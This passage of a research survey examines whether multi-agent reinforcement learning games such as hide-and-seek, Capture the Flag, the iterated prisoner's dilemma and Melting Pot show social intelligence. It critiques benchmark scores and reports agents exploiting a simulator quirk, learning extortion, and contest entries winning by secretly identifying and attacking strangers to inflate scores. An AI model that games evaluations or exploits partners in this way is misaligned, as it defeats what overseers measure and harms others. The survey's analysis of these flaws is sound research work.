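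The evidence from animals is mixed. Primate species that live in larger groups tend to have larger brains for their size, but Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, found that diet matters too. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* found no such role for social life among octopuses, squid and their relatives. Results also vary in tests of what animals can do. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018), in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, report that comparisons between species give conflicting results, but that within a species, individuals from larger groups often perform better, as Australian magpies do. But *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* found little difference in theory of mind between macaques with very different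 social lives.

MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested 96 lemurs from six species and found that those from species with larger groups did better on a social task but not on a nonsocial one. If this holds more widely, living among others improves social skills in particular. An AI experiment in which agents acquire only physical skills, even impressive ones, would then be weak support for the hypothesis.

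### Autocurricula

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) applied this line of thought to learning agents. It starts from what it calls the "problem problem", which is that an agent can become only as clever as its environments require, and researchers have to build each environment by hand. Its example is a one-player version of Go in which the player tries to surround as much of the board as possible with black stones. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones makes the game ordinary Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

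In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that makes learning easier. An autocurriculum is a sequence of tasks that learners create for one another as they adapt. When a co-player changes its strategy, the agent's best response changes, and the agent has to learn to carry out the new one.

Learning among other agents could help with exploration, a standard difficulty in reinforcement learning. An agent that always does what has worked best so far may never discover anything better, so researchers usually make it try other actions, which can reduce its reward. Among other learners, an agent that only does what seems best still meets new situations, because its co-players keep changing. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

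Supporters of this view think cooperation also creates new problems. Fines can save a shared fishery, but everyone would rather leave the fining to others. If the group hires watchmen to impose the fines, it needs a way to keep the watchmen honest.

However, a long sequence of problems doesn't guarantee progress, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner may move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, meeting a new problem each time without improving. One remedy is to train agents against a large and varied set of their own past versions, so that they can't forget how to beat an old strategy. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people escaped the cycle because human culture has an exceptionally long memory.

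*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) restates the argument in terms of data. AI systems have learned mostly from what people have already produced, and to go further they will need to generate new data. An agent in a small, fixed world soon repeats itself, but co-players keep changing what it experiences. The paper also borrows Humphrey's arms race. Lasting relationships make it worthwhile to return favours, which makes it worthwhile to cheat, then to detect cheats, and then to avoid detection.

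The same paper gives some of the best reasons for caution. According to the paper, multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation", in which each innovation builds on earlier ones. In two-player zero-sum games, highly skilled players end up with a few strategies that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Animals don't learn to cooperate from scratch, since mammals, for example, inherit hormonal systems that reward bonding. Social life can even reduce intelligence. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that in mammal groups of close relatives, brain size tends to fall as labour becomes more divided.

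### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), from OpenAI, is the best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum. It put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. An agent saw other agents and objects only if they were in front of it and nothing blocked the view.

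Each episode lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of that time, which let the hiders prepare. On every step after that, each hider received a reward of 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. The agents learned to use boxes and ramps, although they were not directly rewarded for doing so.

| What the agents learned | Episodes of training, roughly |
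|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

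The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. Agents could ride a box only because the simulation let them push themselves along while off the ground, and an agent holding the box beneath it moved the box too.

Each new strategy countered the other team's last one, which is good evidence that competing learners can set one another problems that nobody designed. But the standard model needed 132 million episodes and 34 hours of training before the agents learned to lock the ramps. The researchers normally updated the agents on batches of 64,000 short stretches of play, and with batches of 16,000 or fewer, the agents never learned to do this. When the layout varied less between episodes, fewer of the strategies appeared. The researchers also acknowledge that this environment probably has no seventh stage of strategy.

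To test what general abilities the agents had gained, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents starting from scratch and with agents previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: returning to a starting point after locking a box, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They were slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. The fifth task was to build a shelter around an object. Although hiders build shelters in hide-and-seek, the hide-and-seek agents learned this task slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch and ended up no better at it.

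Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to be reused. Even if that explanation is wrong, the shelter result is a reason not to infer a general ability from one striking behaviour.

None of the five tasks involved another agent, so they couldn't measure social skill. Much of the behavior that emerged in the game itself was tool use. A seeker that drags a ramp to a wall is solving a physical problem, even though the hiders created it. The clearest social achievement was that hiders divided the work, often bringing separate boxes to the building site. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Even this may need little understanding of a teammate, since agents that each take the nearest free box would also divide the work. Teammates had identical rewards and the two teams had opposite ones,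 so no agent had to decide how far to trust another whose interests partly differed from its own.

### Capture the Flag

Capture the Flag has the same division into teams but requires more teamwork. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together on a version of the video game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. Each agent received only the picture on its own screen and the game's points, and the maps changed from game to game. Teammates and opponents came from the same population of 30, usually of similar skill, and altered copies of the better agents replaced the weaker ones during training.

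On maps that were new to both, a pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of human players. Two professional game testers practised against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only a quarter of their games. Part of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions and more accurate aim. They reacted to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, against 559 for people, and hit their target 80% of the time, against 48%. When their accuracy was artificially lowered to the human level, they won less often, but still more often than people did.

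Jaderberg and colleagues also listed 200 yes-or-no facts about the game and checked whether they could predict each one from an agent's internal state with a simple statistical model. They could predict many of them, and one artificial neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. Nobody had trained the agents to represent this. This finding is closer to social cognition than anything measured in hide-and-seek, but who holds a flag is a fact about the game, and an agent can track it without representing what the teammate believes or wants.

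### Training with many different partners

The population of 30 was also meant to give each agent a variety of co-players. As Du and colleagues note, agents need to meet sufficiently diverse behaviour in training to cope with strangers later, though whether they do cope needs a separate test. Variety also gives an agent a reason to work out what kind of co-player it is facing.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, using Overcooked, a cooperative game about making soup. They trained an agent with partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve. The agent could choose its partner's job but was not told the partner's speeds. It had a general-purpose memory but no special component for modelling others.

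The agent learned to give new partners the jobs they were faster at, and outperformed both an agent without memory and one trained with a single partner. The researchers could not read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory at the start of an episode, but could do so more and more accurately as the episode went on. This worked much less well for an agent that had met the same range of partners but had no control over their jobs. The agents therefore formed a detailed record of a partner's abilities mainly when they could use it to influence what the partner did.

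Overcooked is a richer environment than a matrix game, but all the players have the same goal, so the agents had no reason to exploit a partner or protect themselves from one.

### Working out whom one is playing

The strongest recent evidence for the view comes from a game with mixed incentives. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies the prisoner's dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation pays each player 1 per round and mutual defection pays 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Independent learners in this game usually end up defecting.

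Earlier researchers had made learners cooperate through opponent shaping, in which an agent takes account of how its behaviour will change what its co-player learns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two examples, LOLA (2018) and M-FOS (2022). LOLA agents use an explicit model of the opponent to account for their effect on its policy updates, while M-FOS works without such a model. Weis and colleagues say that such methods either make fixed assumptions about how the other player learns or divide the players into fast learners and slow learners that steer them, and they set out to show that neither is necessary.

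Their agents were small neural networks that took in the whole history of an episode. Each learning agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent could find out which kind of co-player it had only by playing.

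The researchers trained agents with two methods. The first, A2C, is a standard algorithm that strengthens actions that turn out better than expected. The second, which they developed, trains a network to predict what comes next in a game, including actions and rewards. Before each move, it uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours the action with the better predicted return. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both methods.

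Weis and colleagues explain this result in several steps and tested each one by training agents separately. They first trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify a strategy during the episode and switch to the best reply. This is in-context learning, in which the network's behaviour adapts to its observations while its weights stay the same.

Next they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner makes cooperation worthwhile for the other player but keeps most of the benefit for itself.

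A simple rule illustrates how this is possible. With these payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Suppose player 1 cooperates 80% of the time after player 2 has cooperated, and always defects after player 2 has defected. If player 2 cooperates in a share c of the rounds, player 1 cooperates in 0.8c of them. In the long run, the average payoffs per round are:

- Player 1: 2c − 0.8c = 1.2c
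- Player 2: 2(0.8c) − c = 0.6c

Player 2 gets its highest payoff, 0.6, by cooperating every time, and player 1 then gets 1.2. Player 2 could make both payoffs zero by refusing to cooperate, but an agent that has learned to find the best reply won't do that, so its ability to adapt makes it exploitable.

Weis and colleagues' agents found their own ways of doing this, which were not necessarily as simple. The extortioner trained with A2C earned about 1.25, and the one trained with the other method earned about 0.9. The second extortioner would have earned more from mutual cooperation, so it was taking a larger share of a smaller total.

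The third step was to train two extortioners against each other, and they became more cooperative. The simple rule helps to explain why. If both players always follow it, cooperation dies out, because each cooperates only 80% as often as the other did in the round before. But if they can learn, each faces a co-player that usually returns cooperation. One more act of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by 1 in that round and raises it by an average of 1.6 in the next, so each player gains by cooperating more than the rule requires.

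In the full experiment, all these pressures act at once. The fixed strategies keep the agents adaptable, which makes them open to extortion by other learners, and mutual extortion then moves them towards cooperation. Partway through training, the agents tried to extort each other at the start of an episode and cooperated more as it went on, which fits this account. The move from mutual extortion to cooperation was less reliable with A2C. With some seeds, pairs of extortioners began to cooperate but later went back to defecting.

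Weis and colleagues also removed parts of the set-up to see which ones mattered. In one version, they told each agent at the start whether it faced a learner or a fixed strategy, and gave it the fixed strategy's five probabilities. The agents no longer had to infer anything, and they ended up defecting against each other. In another version, they removed the fixed strategies so that learners met only learners. This ended in defection too. (For their own method they also changed the data used before the main training, but with A2C they changed only the mix of co-players.)

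These two failures make the explanation much more convincing than the success alone would. The first also shows that hiding information from agents can help cooperation, because agents that knew whom they were facing could treat learners differently from everyone else.

### How far the result supports the view

The second failure weakens the idea that learners supply one another with all the problems they need. When learners met only learners, they settled into defection and stayed there. The researchers prevented this by adding random strategies, which never learned, to the pool. This supports training with diverse co-players more than it supports autocurricula.

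The agents also needed only a modest understanding of their co-players. A fixed strategy has no beliefs or goals, so the best possible model of it is a record of how often it cooperates after each outcome. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call such a model subintentional. Modeling the other learners might require something more sophisticated, but the experiment doesn't show that the agents represented them differently from fixed strategies.

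Cooperation that arises from mutual extortion need not reflect concern for others. Weis and colleagues' agents mostly defected once they had identified a fixed strategy that did not reward cooperation, which would include unconditional cooperation. A defender of the view can reply that Humphrey's hypothesis was about manipulation from the beginning, so extortion is the kind of social skill it predicts. That seems right, but then "social intelligence" includes the ability to take advantage of people, and cooperation between two equally capable agents is little evidence of how either would treat a weaker one.

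In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one network to produce the rule by which another network learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents using the rule ended up cooperating in 99.8% of rounds. Against a simple learner, an agent using the rule cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds but got the learner to cooperate in 92.9%. The cooperation between two agents using the rule is not independent support for the mechanism that Weis and colleagues propose, because during training Lee and colleagues credited each agent in such a pair with the average of the two players' returns.

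Weis and colleagues' experiment is limited mainly by its game. The game has only two actions, one of which is cooperation by definition, and both players see exactly what happened in every round. Almost nothing is hidden except the co-player's strategy. In Cleanup, by contrast, an agent would have to learn how to clean, notice whether others were cleaning, and make its own cleaning depend on theirs before it could extort anyone.

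Other work from 2026 suggests how hard that step may be. Lee and colleagues, who cite Weis and colleagues' result, also tried the Coin Game. They had to use a simpler kind of rule there, and it learned ordinary reinforcement learning with no sign of shaping. They attribute this to the simpler rule, which is plausible because two other shaping methods scored higher in the same tournament. They leave Harvest and Cleanup to future work.

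Larger groups may add a further difficulty. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) tested ten agents in a game where each can give up some of its own reward to help another. Agents that learned to judge one another from experience and gossip did significantly better than agents using LOLA or another shaping method. With ten players, an agent may face a different partner each time it returns a favour, so it has less influence over what any one of them learns.

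*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) comes closer to the hidden information of a full POSG. Its agents try to shape what their co-players believe. The method improved behaviour in small mixed-motive games, but in richer games where players have secret roles, the results depended heavily on technical details of the training. Belief modelling is also built into the method, so its successes can't show that such modelling arises by itself.

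Repeating Weis and colleagues' experiment in a world like Cleanup would also require a source of diverse co-players. In the prisoner's dilemma, five random numbers are enough to define a usable opponent, and some of these opponents will reward cooperation by chance. In Cleanup, a policy with random parameters would mostly wander about, so an agent could learn very little from working out which of these policies it had met.

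## The view that these games should test how agents treat unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together for a billion steps have plenty of time to adapt to one another. They may divide the work in a way that fails as soon as a new partner arrives. This is a convention, an arbitrary pattern of coordination that works only among agents that learned it together. Some researchers therefore put little weight on results from self-play, in which agents train only against copies of themselves or against others learning alongside them. These researchers judge social ability by how agents perform when their partners change.

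Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, tested this in many games, including a simple coordination game. Eight identical-looking players collect items in three colours, and two players who meet earn more the better their collections match. Any colour works equally well for the group. Agents that had trained together with A3C, a standard learning algorithm, earned 4.4 each on average. The researchers then put one of these agents among seven strangers who all collected a single colour, so it only had to see what they were collecting and copy them. It earned 2.7, 1.1 or 1.6, depending on the colour, while agents that had trained among those strangers earned between 3.2 and 3.7.

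Elsewhere in machine learning, researchers routinely test a system on examples it did not see in training. This takes a lot of work in reinforcement learning, where somebody has to build each new environment. Leibo and colleagues point out that multi-agent researchers can make a new test with less work by putting new co-players in an existing environment.

Proponents of this view illustrate what such a test should cover with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars have to cope with many kinds of social situation and with drivers they have never met, and traffic still has to flow if every car drives the way they do.

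### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, is a set of partially observable stochastic games and a procedure for testing agents in them. Each game, called a substrate, includes the map, the objects, the physical rules and the rewards. The agents under test are the focal population, and the unfamiliar agents they meet, called bots, are the background population. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario.

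Researchers may train the focal agents on the substrate however they like, but the agents first meet the bots in the test. Training stops when the test begins, although an agent with memory can still learn in context during an episode.

The score for a scenario is the focal per-capita return, which is the average return of the agents under test:

R̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

Here Rᵢ is the return of the player in seat i, m is the number of focal seats, and cᵢ is 1 if a focal agent has seat i and 0 if a bot does, so the bots' returns do not count. E averages over chance events in the game and over the policies that might fill the seats.

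The test fills each focal seat by an independent random draw from the trained agents, so one agent can take several seats and another none. This penalises a fixed division of labour, because agents have to take up whichever job needs doing to do well. Suppose seven agents have learned to play Cleanup together, and two of them always clean the river while the other five only eat apples. One scenario has four focal seats and three bots that never clean. The chance of drawing four eaters is (5/7)⁴, or about 26%, and in those episodes nobody cleans.

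The scenarios come in several modes:

- In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots. This usually tests whether a group's cooperation survives a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the focal agents. This often tests whether a newcomer can pick up the conventions of the group it joins.
- In universalization mode, there are no bots and a single policy fills every seat. This tests what would happen if everyone behaved the same way.

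(Some scenarios divide the seats equally.) Universalization can show that agents depend on specialists when self-play hides it. In a game about keeping two linked chemical cycles running, agents trained with OPRE, an algorithm designed for multi-agent learning, earned 237.9 each in self-play and 1.5 under universalization.

The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles.

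Designers usually make a bot by choosing a behaviour and training the bot with extra rewards for it. For more complicated behaviour, such as cleaning the river only while others are cleaning, they train several simple skills and link them with a short program. They can then create scenarios in which a fixed strategy fails. In two of the Cleanup scenarios, for example, the bots alternate between cleaning and eating every 250 steps. In one, the bots clean first, so an agent that watches the opening and then commits to one role will choose to eat and miss its turn to clean. In the other, the bots eat first, and an agent that never forgives will conclude that they have cheated it. An agent can succeed in both by cleaning while the bots eat and eating while they clean.

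The designers acknowledge that a bot may need little understanding to act as a trustworthy partner. In one version of Commons Harvest, rooms have two entrances, and a pair of agents can defend a room only if each trusts the other to guard one entrance and not to overharvest. No available algorithm reliably learned to do this, so the designers penalised some bots during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. These bots then guarded one entrance and picked apples only on their own side. A partner would find them trustworthy, although they had learned only not to cross the line.

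### A reversal in Commons Harvest

The open-field version of Commons Harvest shows how far results can change when agents meet unfamiliar partners. Leibo and colleagues trained each agent in one group of sixteen A3C agents to maximise its own reward, and each agent in a second group to maximise that group's average reward. The table gives the focal per-capita return, which in this game is the number of apples per agent.

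| Test | Bots among the 16 players | Selfish agents | Shared-reward agents | Agents moving at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 16.1 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| First scenario | 2 | 16.1 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Second scenario | 6 | 16.7 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Universalization | 0 | 16.1 | 51.1 | 30.3 |

In self-play, the selfish agents stripped the field and earned about half as much as agents moving at random, which presumably picked too slowly to exhaust it. Sharing rewards more than tripled the return. But with six bots in the field, the shared-reward agents earned only a third as much as the selfish ones.

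The bots harvest greedily and readily fire the beam that removes other players. Leaving an apple on the tree is worthwhile only if the patch survives, and around these bots it often doesn't. The shared-reward agents also had no reason to learn to protect a patch. Because each agent received the group's average reward, an apple was worth the same to it no matter who ate it, so driving a rival away gained nothing. Leibo and colleagues explain similar reversals in two other games by saying that agents trained on shared reward learn only to cooperate, so defectors can exploit them.

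How shared-reward agents compare with selfish ones depends on the number of strangers. With two bots, the shared-reward agents in the table did about as well as the selfish ones. Shared-reward agents trained with two other algorithms, OPRE and V-MPO, kept a clear lead with two bots (23.7 against 16.1 for OPRE, and 24.5 against 16.2 for V-MPO) and lost it only with six. Version 2.0 rebuilt the game with five focal agents and two bots, and Agapiou and colleagues report that shared-reward agents did best there. They had also changed the learning algorithms, so the smaller number of strangers may not be the whole reason. The reversal doesn't show that shared rewards generally make agents easy to exploit.

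The selfish agents' score of 16.7 apples isn't evidence of skill with strangers either. They earned about 16 in every row of the table, as we would expect of agents that take what they can regardless of who else is there. The designers intended agents to harvest sparingly and use the beam on any bot that comes near a patch. Even an agent trained directly on this scenario for up to a billion steps didn't find that solution, and it earned 16.5.

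To compare results between games, Leibo and colleagues rescale each scenario's returns so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. On this scale, the selfish agents scored nearly 1 in the scenario with six bots by overharvesting a shared resource.

### The 2023 contest

In 2023, researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind ran a public contest based on Melting Pot. AIcrowd, which hosted it, told entrants that success would require "true cooperative intelligence". *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) informally defines this as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across a wide range of environments and partners.

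The contest used four substrates. One was Cleanup, and another was a prisoner's dilemma in which players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" items before they meet. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players with different tastes in berries all benefit if they plant the same colour. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms, earn reward by claiming walls, and can break into one another's rooms.

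Entrants could practise on 22 public scenarios. In the final, 23 teams were ranked on 51 scenarios that the organisers had held back, with 80 episodes of each. The test was not completely blind, because teams had received scores on 12 of the 51 during a ten-day practice round and could adjust their agents. Eight teams beat the best published baseline.

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the winning entry, which used a hard-coded policy for each substrate and no learning. In Territory: Rooms, each agent begins by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence. If a neighbour doesn't do the same, the agent classifies it as a stranger. The agents then stay out of strangers' range of fire and try to remove each one from the game during the delay after it fires. In Cleanup, the agents line up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water become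 the cleaners.

The designers built Melting Pot to reveal when agents depend on familiar partners, but the winner used a private convention to tell familiar partners from strangers. Other leading teams had similar ideas. One made its agents paint the walls of their room in a recognisable pattern. Another had its agents line up at the river and assigned jobs according to how many had arrived.

A signal like this raises the score because only the focal agents' returns count. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, and that this problem was worse for hard-coded policies than for learned ones. In one recorded episode, two focal agents worked together to kill the only bot and then shared the territory. The top two teams also did very well in a few substrates and badly in the others.

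### Inferring abilities from scores

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest's results to estimate which cooperative abilities the entries had. Joel Leibo, one of Melting Pot's designers, is a co-author.

The organisers had annotated each scenario with 16 tags, each marking whether the scenario made a particular demand, such as reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicate tags and kept only those that were associated with lower scores, since a real demand should make a scenario harder. This left seven tags: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, convention following, time pressure, being a visitor, and "prosocial newcomers".

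They then fitted a measurement layout, a statistical model that connects demands, abilities and scores. For each entry, the model has an ability θⱼ for each demand j, and a base chance ρ that applies when the demand is absent. All of these lie between 0 and 1. If δᵢⱼ is 1 when test i makes demand j and 0 when it doesn't, then:

- λᵢⱼ = (1 − δᵢⱼ)ρ + δᵢⱼθⱼ is how well the entry should do on demand j.
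- Λᵢ = λᵢ₁ × λᵢ₂ × … × λᵢ₇ is its expected score on the test, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Because the model multiplies the seven terms, an entry that lacks one ability can't make up for it with more of another. The actual scores vary around Λᵢ, and Bayesian inference uses them to find the likely values of θⱼ and ρ.

A ranking can mislead, as in this example with invented numbers. Entry A has a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.5, while entry B has 0.90 and 0.8. Suppose no scenario makes any of the other six demands. When reciprocity isn't needed either, all seven terms equal the base chance, so A should score 0.95⁷, or about 0.70.

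| | Reciprocity not needed | Reciprocity needed | Average if half the scenarios need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Entry B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

B does better than A whenever a scenario requires reciprocity, but A wins the contest overall. B would win only if about four in five scenarios required reciprocity.

Tešić and colleagues found something like this in the real results. The higher-scoring entries had significantly higher base chances, meaning they did especially well where the tagged demands were absent. They were also stronger in some abilities, but some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and convention following. Several entries with learned policies had high base chances, as did some hard-coded ones. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams may have specialised in situations where cooperation brought no advantage.

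These estimates depend on how the scenarios were tagged. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism always occurred in the same scenarios, as did teaching and sanctioning, so an entry's skill at one can't be separated from its skill at the others in that group. Some tags applied to very few scenarios, which makes the estimates for those abilities uncertain and may be why the entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or time pressure. The model also predicted some entries' scores poorly, so the paper draws its profiles only from entries for which the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores that weren't used to fit it.

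Choosing tags because they were associated with lower scores could also have excluded tags for some real abilities. An agent might do better in a scenario that requires a cooperative skill because cooperation is highly rewarded there. Tešić and colleagues accept that such tags may matter, but say the data are too sparse to use them.

A more serious problem is that the model doesn't account for which game an entry was playing. Trivedi and colleagues list convention following as an expected behaviour in only two of the contest's substrates, Cleanup and Allelopathic Harvest. If the tags are distributed in a similar way, an entry could appear to be good at following conventions because it was good at those two games. An earlier analysis for the contest report suggests that this matters, because the features that best predicted scores were visitor mode and two games, Cleanup and Territory: Rooms.

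The reanalysis is therefore much better evidence that the ranking did not measure cooperative ability than it is of any particular entry's abilities. The winner's code and the bots' poor returns also support the first conclusion, and neither depends on the tags.

### Can a score stand for an ability?

The page for Melting Pot's Python package, *dm-meltingpot*, on PyPI describes the score as a way to rank algorithms "by their ability to generalize to novel social situations". Interpreting the score this way has at least three problems, even when no entries are hard-coded.

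One difficulty with this test is that an agent may score well mainly because its partners are competent. In a cooking game where four players must work together, A3C agents earned nothing in self-play. One of them earned 211.7 when it joined three competent bots, but an agent moving at random earned 198.6 in the same position. In some of the cooking scenarios in version 2.0, the random agent scored higher than every trained one because it stayed out of the bots' way.

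Rescaling can also give high scores to agents that perform poorly. In the Coin Game, where taking the other player's coins hurts that player, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent received a high score. Agapiou and colleagues examined the agents' behavior and found that none had learned to cooperate.

Finally, agents can sometimes score well with unfamiliar partners by exploiting them. One prisoner's dilemma scenario places a visitor among seven bots that nearly always cooperate. Selfish A3C agents scored 30.9 in this scenario, while shared-reward agents scored 5.7. Defecting against a cooperator raises the visitor's payoff from 3 to 4 but lowers the pair's total from 6 to 4. The contest's public scenarios included a similar one, although the organisers' definition of cooperative intelligence includes promoting social welfare.

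The designers can reply that they never meant to rely on a single number. They wanted a clear measure that works in every game, and the obvious alternative, the total return of all players, is always zero in a zero-sum game. From the start, Leibo and colleagues also proposed measuring how the focal agents affect the bots' returns and how equally those returns are spread. On average, the bots earned more alongside shared-reward agents than alongside selfish ones. The contest's ranking didn't use these additional measures, though they would have exposed its winners.

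Trivedi and colleagues concede much of the criticism. They had expected learned policies, which they thought would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and had not planned for hand-written ones. They conclude that they should have ranked teams separately on each substrate, made the held-back scenarios more varied, and used several measures of social welfare. They also think that hand-written rules did well partly because the games were easy to understand, and that trained agents might have the advantage in more complicated games.

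These changes would make it harder to win by attacking strangers, but they wouldn't separate cooperative ability from general competence. An agent that finds its way around quickly and aims well will tend to score higher on every measure. Comparing closely matched scenarios may be better than averaging over all 51, which hides the differences between them. In Cleanup's two turn-taking scenarios, for example, the map, the rules and the skills needed are the same, and the bots differ only in whether they clean or eat first. If an agent does well in one and badly in the other, its competence can't explain the difference, so the difference is evidence of how it responds to partners.

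Later tests have changed the protocol. The Concordia contest, a successor for agents built on language models, used only scenarios that reward cooperation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contest ended with a round in which the five best entries played one another. A private signal among copies of one agent should be much less useful in such a round. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) draws the maps and hidden rules of Cleanup and Commons Harvest from tens of millions of configurations, too many for anyone to write a policy for each. *NormGym* (2026) focuses on newcomers, who join a community with arbitrary rules, such as always leaving by the left-hand door, and have to learn them from how the others react.

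## The sceptical view that social-looking behaviour says little about social cognition

Suppose two agents in Commons Harvest are guarding the two entrances to a room of apples. At step 300, one leaves its post and eats the apples on its partner's side, while the partner stays at its own post. Several quite different policies would produce this behaviour, though an observer might say that the agent betrayed its partner's trust.

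| Why the agent might leave | How to tell |
|---|---|
| It has learned to change places about 300 steps into an episode | It leaves at step 300 even when it has no partner |
| It guards only while it can see its partner | It leaves as soon as a wall hides the partner |
| It expects a partner that has guarded reliably to go on guarding | It stays longer with a partner that has wandered off before |

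Only the last policy involves an expectation about the partner, and even that could be a running count of how often the partner has stayed at its post. "Trust" and "betrayal" describe the observer's interpretation of the episode, and the agent may have nothing corresponding to either.

Sceptics accept that agents in these games cooperate, exploit and mislead one another, but doubt that this tells us much about how the agents do it. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) describe the general difficulty that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states.

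New situations can distinguish policies that agreed in the original experiment, as in the table. But two agents may choose the same action after every possible history and still compute that action differently. One might work out what its partner believes, while the other looks up the action in an enormous list. No behavioural experiment can tell these agents apart, so researchers would have to examine their internal workings.

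### Morgan's canon and the intentional stance

Psychologists who study animals have faced this problem for more than a century. In the 1890s the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed what became known as Morgan's canon, a rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it fairly. Morgan's terrier could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Morgan's Canon* recounts that the dog first lifted the latch by accident and that doing so eventually became a habit. A visitor who hadn't watched the dog learn might have concluded that it understood latches.

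AI researchers can also watch their agents learn, since they can save and replay every stage of training. This helps them less than it helped Morgan. Trial and error was an alternative to insight as an explanation of the dog's behaviour, but it produces everything a reinforcement learning agent can do. Through trial and error, the Overcooked agent trained by Mon-Williams and colleagues learned to keep a detailed record of its partners' abilities.

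Critics of Morgan's canon object that nobody has properly defined "higher" and "lower" psychological processes, and defining them is even harder for neural networks than for animals. A lookup table of responses involves no psychology, but in Commons Harvest it would need an entry for every history an agent might encounter. If simplicity is measured by size, a compact model of the partner could be the simpler explanation.

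Curry writes in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* that researchers have often misread Morgan's canon as condemning any mentalistic explanation of behaviour that also has a behaviourist one. Morgan later added that complex interpretations are acceptable for a species that has shown independent signs of high intelligence.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a more generous approach, which he called the intentional stance. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. People playing against a chess program assume that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, because they cannot predict its moves from its code. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way, over a wide range of situations, really does have beliefs and desires.

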